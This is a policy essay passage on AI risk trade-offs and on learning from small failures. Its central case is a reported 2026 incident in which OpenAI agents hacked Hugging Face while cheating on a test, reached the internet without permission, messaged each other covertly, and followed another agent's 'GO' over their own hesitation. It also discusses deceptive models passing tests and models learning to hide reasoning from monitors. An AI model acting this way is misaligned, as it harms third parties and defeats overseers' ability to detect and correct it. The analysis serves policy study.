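Refusing a technology can also leave people exposed to other catastrophes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that well-aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. He sees developing or refusing it as a choice between different sets of hazards.

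Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent a year. Without superintelligence, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. Now suppose superintelligence carries a one-time extinction risk of 5 percent but removes all the other risks if it goes well. Launching it would raise the chance of surviving the century to 95 percent, so refusing it forever would be more dangerous.

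The same numbers support launching quickly much less strongly. Waiting ten years would add only about 1 percentage point of risk from other causes. If safety research in that decade could cut AI risk from 5 percent to less than 4 percent, waiting would be safer than launching immediately. The example also favors launching by assuming that superintelligence removes every other danger, when AI may make some of them worse along the way. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept even more risk.

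### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much extinction risk economic growth might justify. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society has to decide how long to run it. Let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*.

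Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, and a typical estimate of the value of a year of life is $250,000, so *v* is about 6. If *δ* is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so society should switch the AI on. If *δ* is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should leave it off. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", but the example shows that a small difference in the risk can reverse the decision.

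As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. With *δ* at 1 percent, society should stop once *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ*, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and *v* reaches 10 after a 55-fold increase in consumption. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, *v* reaches 10 after consumption has risen by only 57 percent, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

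The difference is so large because when *γ* is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, no matter how rich people become. On a scale where an average American's well-being today is 6, the ceiling for *γ* = 2 is 7. Suppose an AI could provide infinite wealth immediately, in exchange for a one-time risk of extinction. A society that would otherwise stay at 6 forever should accept a risk of up to one in seven, or 14 percent, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. Jones's limit is half that, about 7 percent, because growth of 2 percent a year would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway.

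Longer lives affect the acceptable risk of extinction much more than wealth does. Jones also considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest one-time risk worth accepting in each case.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
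|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Money can only improve a life so much, but that limit doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones describes those years as being "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how long people live. For people who are already comfortable, economic growth is therefore a poor reason to risk extinction, and More's hope of curing aging is a much better one. People in poor countries might reasonably accept a larger risk for growth, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

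Jones leaves out two things that would favor caution. His second model, which produced the table, compares using the AI with never using it, although he notes that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden 2024), which extends his work, finds that pausing is the best choice in some cases, after a correction to its code in August 2025. Jones also treats the certain death of 10 percent of the population as no better or worse than a 10 percent chance of extinction. Many people would consider the extinction risk worse, because it also threatens everyone who might live later.

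### People alive now and people who might live later

The case for delay depends heavily on how much future people count. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, if they do count, even a very long delay in technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could last for a billion years, raising the chance of that future by 1 percentage point would be worth 10 million years of it, far more than the decade lost to a ten-year delay.

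In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

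Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery analogy correctly includes the deaths from doing nothing. But a patient risks only her own life and can refuse the operation, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy do.

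The 97 percent figure also depends on adding up life-years without regard to who gets them. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to mean the expected share of the population that dies. If an AI were certain to kill 97 percent of people and let the other 240 million live for 1,400 years, the survivors would have 336 billion years between them, compared with the 320 billion that all 8 billion people have left today. Under the model, launching that AI would therefore be the better choice, a conclusion almost nobody would accept.

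Bostrom's more realistic models let people wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best wait of about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best wait is more than nine years. He concludes that developers should move quickly until they have AGI and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, because they can learn the most about safety once they can study the actual system. He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly run pause could push the work into military programs or become a permanent ban.

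These waits are probably too short, because the models make people die too quickly. They assume that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years if the death rate never changes with age. In a world of 8 billion, that would be 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. With that rate, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. (The right answer is somewhat lower, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older.)

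In another invented example, people who agree on the facts can still reach opposite decisions because their values differ. Suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone if developers launch it now and a 5 percent chance if they wait ten years. During the wait, about 7.5 percent of people now alive would die, and causes other than superintelligence would add 1 percentage point to the extinction risk.

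| What people value | Launch now | Wait ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years left for people now alive, if success means 1,400 years | 1,260 | 1,240 | Launch |
| Average years left for people now alive, if success adds 20 years | 54 | 56 | Wait |
| Chance that humanity has a future | 90% | 94% | Wait |

The first two rows differ in what AI can do for medicine, so the difference between them is partly about facts. But someone who expects 1,400-year lives and sees little value in living past 80 would have a similar reason to wait.

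The choice between launching now and waiting also depends on whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Launching now leads to 800 million expected deaths among people now alive. Waiting leads to about 970 million, with 600 million during the delay and 370 million from the remaining risk of an AI catastrophe. Launching is better if every death counts equally, but waiting is better if a death in an extinction counts at least 1.4 times as much as an ordinary one. Many people would accept that weighting because extinction also ends everything the victims hoped to leave behind.

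Counting future generations makes waiting the better choice, even if humanity's future is much shorter than a billion years. In the first row, waiting deprives people now alive of 20 years each, or 160 billion years of life in total. If surviving means only another 1,000 years with 8 billion people, raising the chance of survival by 4 percentage points is worth 320 billion years of life, twice the loss from waiting.

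## Whether small AI failures teach enough in time

A society can survive many risky trials if it learns from each failure how to make the next trial safer. Opponents of precaution often expect this to happen with AI because they think systems will fail in small ways long before one could fail catastrophically, giving developers and governments time to correct the problem. If so, Wildavsky's preference for trial and error could survive the objection about ruin, because people would learn about even this danger from minor failures first.

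### What people need in order to learn from an error

In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour, and many people blamed automated trading for part of the fall. The damage was limited, everyone saw it, and investigators had records of the trades. Regulators then introduced new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Trial and error worked fairly well here because five conditions held:

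1. The harm was bounded, so the people who learned from it could still act.
2. Somebody noticed the error.
3. People could trace it to a likely cause.
4. They did something about the cause before the same thing happened again.
5. The system that failed didn't conceal what it had done.

A failure can easily miss one of these conditions. If each condition holds four times out of five, independently of the others, people learn from only about a third of failures. But if ten small failures come before a large one, there is a 98 percent chance that people learn from at least one of them. So people who trust trial and error don't need every failure to be instructive, as long as there are many small ones and people don't miss them all for the same reason. Concealment is especially worrying because a system that can conceal one error can probably conceal the next.

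### Why AI failures might start small

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for relying on small failures in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They doubt that anyone can usefully forecast extinction from AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. A sepsis prediction tool seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Other hospitals could learn from this failure, though it was serious.

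Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI that pursues the wrong goal. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal if it took the order literally, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. They argue that any system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before people trust it with important ones, so a system without common sense would fail early.

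For the dangers that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They define it more broadly than Wildavsky did, to include preparations that limit the damage if harm occurs, such as early-warning systems, reporting of adverse events, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast this approach with "the false comfort of prediction".

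People who fear losing control of AI reply that a dangerous system might pass all the early tests. If its goals conflicted with its developers', it would have a reason to behave well while they could still shut it down, and to act on its goals only once they couldn't. Weaker systems might fail, but in clumsier ways that reveal little about what a stronger one would do. Developers might therefore get no clear warning before a takeover.

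Testing can nearly rule out a clumsily unsafe model, but it can't distinguish a safe model from a deceptive one, which is unsafe but behaves well whenever it might be under test. Suppose developers think a new model has a 50 percent chance of being safe, a 45 percent chance of being clumsy, and a 5 percent chance of being deceptive, and that a clumsy model has a 30 percent chance of failing each test. If the model passes ten tests, the chance that it is clumsy falls to about 2 percent, but the chance that it is deceptive rises to about 9 percent.

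Narayanan and Kapoor consider this objection and call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can look inside a model, while a bank can't look inside a dishonest employee's mind, and better AI also helps people detect deception. These advantages are real, but they are enough only if detection improves as quickly as the systems do. The essay gives reasons to hope that it will but doesn't establish it.

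The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also assumes that AI's risks come mainly from its use in the world rather than its development. Events in 2026 cast serious doubt on that assumption.

### What went wrong in 2026, and when people found out

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The agents ran mostly on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in detail how long the warning signs had been there.

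On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a software service they all used, asking for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team saw signs of both problems in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage didn't know how much those signs mattered. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests. By July 8 agents were online and leaving messages again, and within days they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

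OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, 68 days after the first note and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Most already had the right answers, but many kept hacking because they believed the grader also checked how they had found the answers. It didn't, so the extra hacking did not raise their scores.

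Other cases came out more slowly. In September, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) described several that had surfaced in the previous two weeks. OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki site to exchange messages despite restrictions on doing so, and had attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious software. The repository attack came before the one on Hugging Face but became public only in September.

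MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, also cite cyberattacks on government websites in Australia and the United States, and a report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The important ones may be hard to pick out among so many. They note that the attacks happened during research and testing, before any release to customers, and argue that this is a new problem for policy because the developers' tests themselves harmed other people. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

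### How well the conditions held

The harm at Hugging Face was limited, but not because anyone had planned it that way. The agents gained administrator-level control of several of the company's computer clusters, and later of a research cluster at OpenAI. They took a limited amount of private data because they were looking for exam answers. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage. Wildavsky wanted society to sample the unknown in small doses, which works as a safety policy only if someone keeps the doses small.

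Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, accepts that minor AI incidents may be a good sign, because they show that people are learning. But he points out that the accumulated losses could eventually become more than a company or country will accept. He also expects AI agents to make Perrow's "normal accidents" more common, because the agents may act too quickly for people to understand an error before its effects spread.

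Noticing the problem was the weakest point. The evidence was inside OpenAI for weeks, but the people who had it were not the people who could act on it. This is an ordinary management failure that companies can fix, but it still counts against the theory that small errors teach, because the lesson has to reach someone in charge. Outsiders waited even longer for the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24 that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published one on August 26.

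Tracing went much better. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident within a day of its alert, because it had records of their actions and written reasoning. That would be much harder with a model that a stranger had downloaded and run on private computers. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between transport and social media, and expect some uses of AI to resemble each. When a car's brakes fail, people can usually tell which company is to blame, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does.

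OpenAI's first correction, in early July, closed only the routes its security team knew about, and the agents soon found others. The second was much more thorough. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and testing where they can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

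These safeguards help OpenAI catch bad behavior but don't remove its causes. OpenAI concluded that its agents were "not thoroughly discerning" about whom they worked with. One agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized and paused, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The company is training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions and to stop safely when a task is impossible. It accepts that future incidents may differ from this one, so the training could miss the next problem.

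### Whether the next system will be as easy to catch

Kapoor and Narayanan think the summer's events mostly supported their view, because people learned about rogue agents while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. They blame OpenAI for not using known methods of control, which they say would have prevented the break-in, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also admit that in their 2025 essay they paid too little attention to risks during development and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

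Advocates of permissionless innovation are right that the warning came early enough to be useful. The agents' written reasoning was candid, and some agents refused to take part, one because the hacking was "clearly unethical". But the published cases include only failures that people found, and they would look much the same if other systems had concealed theirs. The clumsiness of the known failures is therefore weak evidence that there are no hidden ones.

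Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that investigated the break-in, drew nearly the opposite lesson. MacCarthy and Beier quote her as saying that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and that she wasn't sure there would be another warning as clear before it was too late. Her worry is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's relief. The clear warning is reassuring about AI in 2026, but a system that is better at concealment might not give one.

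Training can also strengthen behavior that developers want to prevent. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. During the run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July.

OpenAI's main correction depends on reading what its models write as they reason. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because researchers improved their monitoring using what they learned from the incident. More importantly, the monitor works only while models write down what they are doing. If developers respond to each incident by penalizing what the monitor finds, models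 might learn to do the same things without mentioning them in their reasoning. Developers would then lose this way of detecting the next incident.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has tried to turn such signs into a warning scale. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels, starting at Level 0 for normal operation. At Level 1, worrying behavior appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same behavior. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* puts the summer's incidents at Level 2. A shared scale should help governments avoid both panic and complacency. But its warning signs include models concealing their reasoning or changing their behavior to pass an evaluation, and a model that did either well could keep the official level low while the danger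 rose.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Car makers could easily have avoided lead in the early 1920s, for example, but 50 years later millions of engines ran on leaded petrol.

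OpenAI faced a small version of the dilemma over two months. In late May it could have dealt with the problem by interrupting a training run and fixing one service. By late July it had to quarantine the model, delay its most advanced training and strengthen security across its research systems. But OpenAI's ignorance in May was partly avoidable, since one team had already seen the evidence. Better communication can shorten, though not eliminate, the period in which people don't know enough to act.

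Early rules can become entrenched too, so the dilemma doesn't clearly favor strict rules at the start. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They think California's SB 1047 would have aged just as badly. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation* (Frazier, 2025) therefore proposes that AI laws expire unless legislators renew them, and that a national clearinghouse compare the results of different states' rules. Expiry dates are a sensible protection against bad rules, but they also give opponents of good rules a regular chance to end them.

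Like Wildavsky, Collingridge wanted decisions to be decentralized and people to learn quickly and at little expense, but he also thought people should avoid technologies that don't allow this. For AI, that would favor small increases in capability, and models that a developer can withdraw over models that anyone can copy. It would also count against training a much more powerful model before anyone understood the failures of the last one. Developers would have to make sure that people can correct their mistakes, which Wildavsky assumed most new technologies already allow.

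### Ways to learn faster without prior approval

Several writers want governments to get better at learning from AI failures without requiring companies to ask permission first. The most ambitious plan is Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), which proposes that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They argue that hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

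Many of their proposals would cost companies little. A federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, but that never took effect, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Audits would cost more, but they think even that burden would be small. They also want some rules to apply only after a specified trigger, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability. This is a good response to the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators can agree on a rule before they know whether they will need it.

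Winter and Bullock are less convincing when they say governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on these preparations. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money a thousand times over, but the same reasoning would support nearly any project with some connection to AI safety. The shortage of experts is also a bigger constraint than money. They acknowledge that governments struggle to hire experts whom companies can pay far more, and some of the people a government did hire would otherwise be making models safer at those companies.

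They take seriously the objection that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. But they had also warned that an unprepared government might regulate clumsily and too harshly, and soon afterward, in June, the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's best models off the market. This partly answers the objection, because the government took drastic action even without a suitable law. Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on extraordinary intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute suggests that governments end up doing this because resilience requires Congress and many agencies to work together, while the executive branch can impose a restriction alone.

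Preparation preserves a government's option to regulate later, but development continues in the meantime, and some things will be impossible to undo. Waiting has option value only if the government can still prevent the harm once it knows the facts. If a system has already escaped control, even a well-staffed and well-informed agency may be unable to do anything useful.

Incident reporting helps people outside a company learn of failures the company already knows about. It takes some staff time and could expose secrets if agencies handle the reports badly. State deadlines such as New York's 72 hours can shorten the time between noticing an incident and reporting it, but not the time it takes to notice. Laws that cover only critical incidents may also miss the minor ones, which trial and error depends on. Whistleblower protection can help when an employee sees a danger and the company won't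 act. California's SB 53 protects such disclosures only when they come from employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so Winter and Bullock want a broader federal law. Such protection would have helped at OpenAI in May only if somebody on the team had understood how serious the signs were.

**Embedded evaluators** are outsiders who work inside a company, much as bank examiners do. After the break-in, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior independently and published their own report. Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidize organizations like METR to work closely with developers on testing new models. Outsiders could then look for problems before an incident as well as after it.

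Regular access of this kind could fix the problem of May 2026 more directly than a reporting law, because an evaluator might see the warning signs before the company's leaders do. But it requires companies to trust outsiders with valuable secrets, and there are few qualified evaluators. If a company can remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports, the public may learn less than the evaluators do. And if access is voluntary, the companies that most need outside evaluation may refuse it.

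*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), an essay by a chartered engineer writing under that pseudonym, opposes rules based on speculative harms, partly because they can prevent the experiments that would show whether the harms are real. Its main proposal is an observatory that would collect data on how people use a technology, along with reports of incidents and near misses. The observatory would have a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use.

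Near misses are a valuable part of this plan, since they let people learn without anyone getting hurt. The essay also says that evidence from testing should allow action before people suffer harm, which makes it less hostile to precaution than its opening suggests. It doesn't say how strong the evidence has to be. A body that acts quickly will sometimes restrict companies wrongly, so it would need published standards and a fast appeal. It would also have to monitor developers' own tests, not just their customers' use. If it had watched only customers, it would have missed the agents at OpenAI until they reached somebody else's computers.

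| Proposal | Main cost | Condition it repairs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reports | Staff time, risk of leaked secrets | Noticing, tracing | Failures the company hasn't found |
| Whistleblower protection | Some frivolous claims and leaks | Noticing | Dangers no employee understands |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to secrets, scarce experts | Noticing, tracing | Companies that refuse |
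| Government capacity with triggers | Public money, scarce experts | Correcting in time | Dangers that no trigger covers |
| Observatory with fast powers | Public money, mistaken orders | Noticing, correcting in time | Systems that behave well when watched |

Each of these helps people learn from a failure, but none does much to limit how bad the first one is. To limit that, developers have to contain a test before they run it. OpenAI tested its agents with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the agents could do. It later found that using the public version of ChatGPT's instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems. But researchers learn less about what a model could do without safeguards if they test it with all of them on, so they need strong isolation when they remove the safeguards.

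MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for such experiments. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens already follow such rules, which specify the containment each pathogen requires. A similar rule for AI would be anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, but it wouldn't require a company to prove its model is safe or to get approval for each release. It would make some tests slower and more expensive. It would also protect less as models improved, since every sandbox has weaknesses and a sufficiently capable system might find one its developers had missed.
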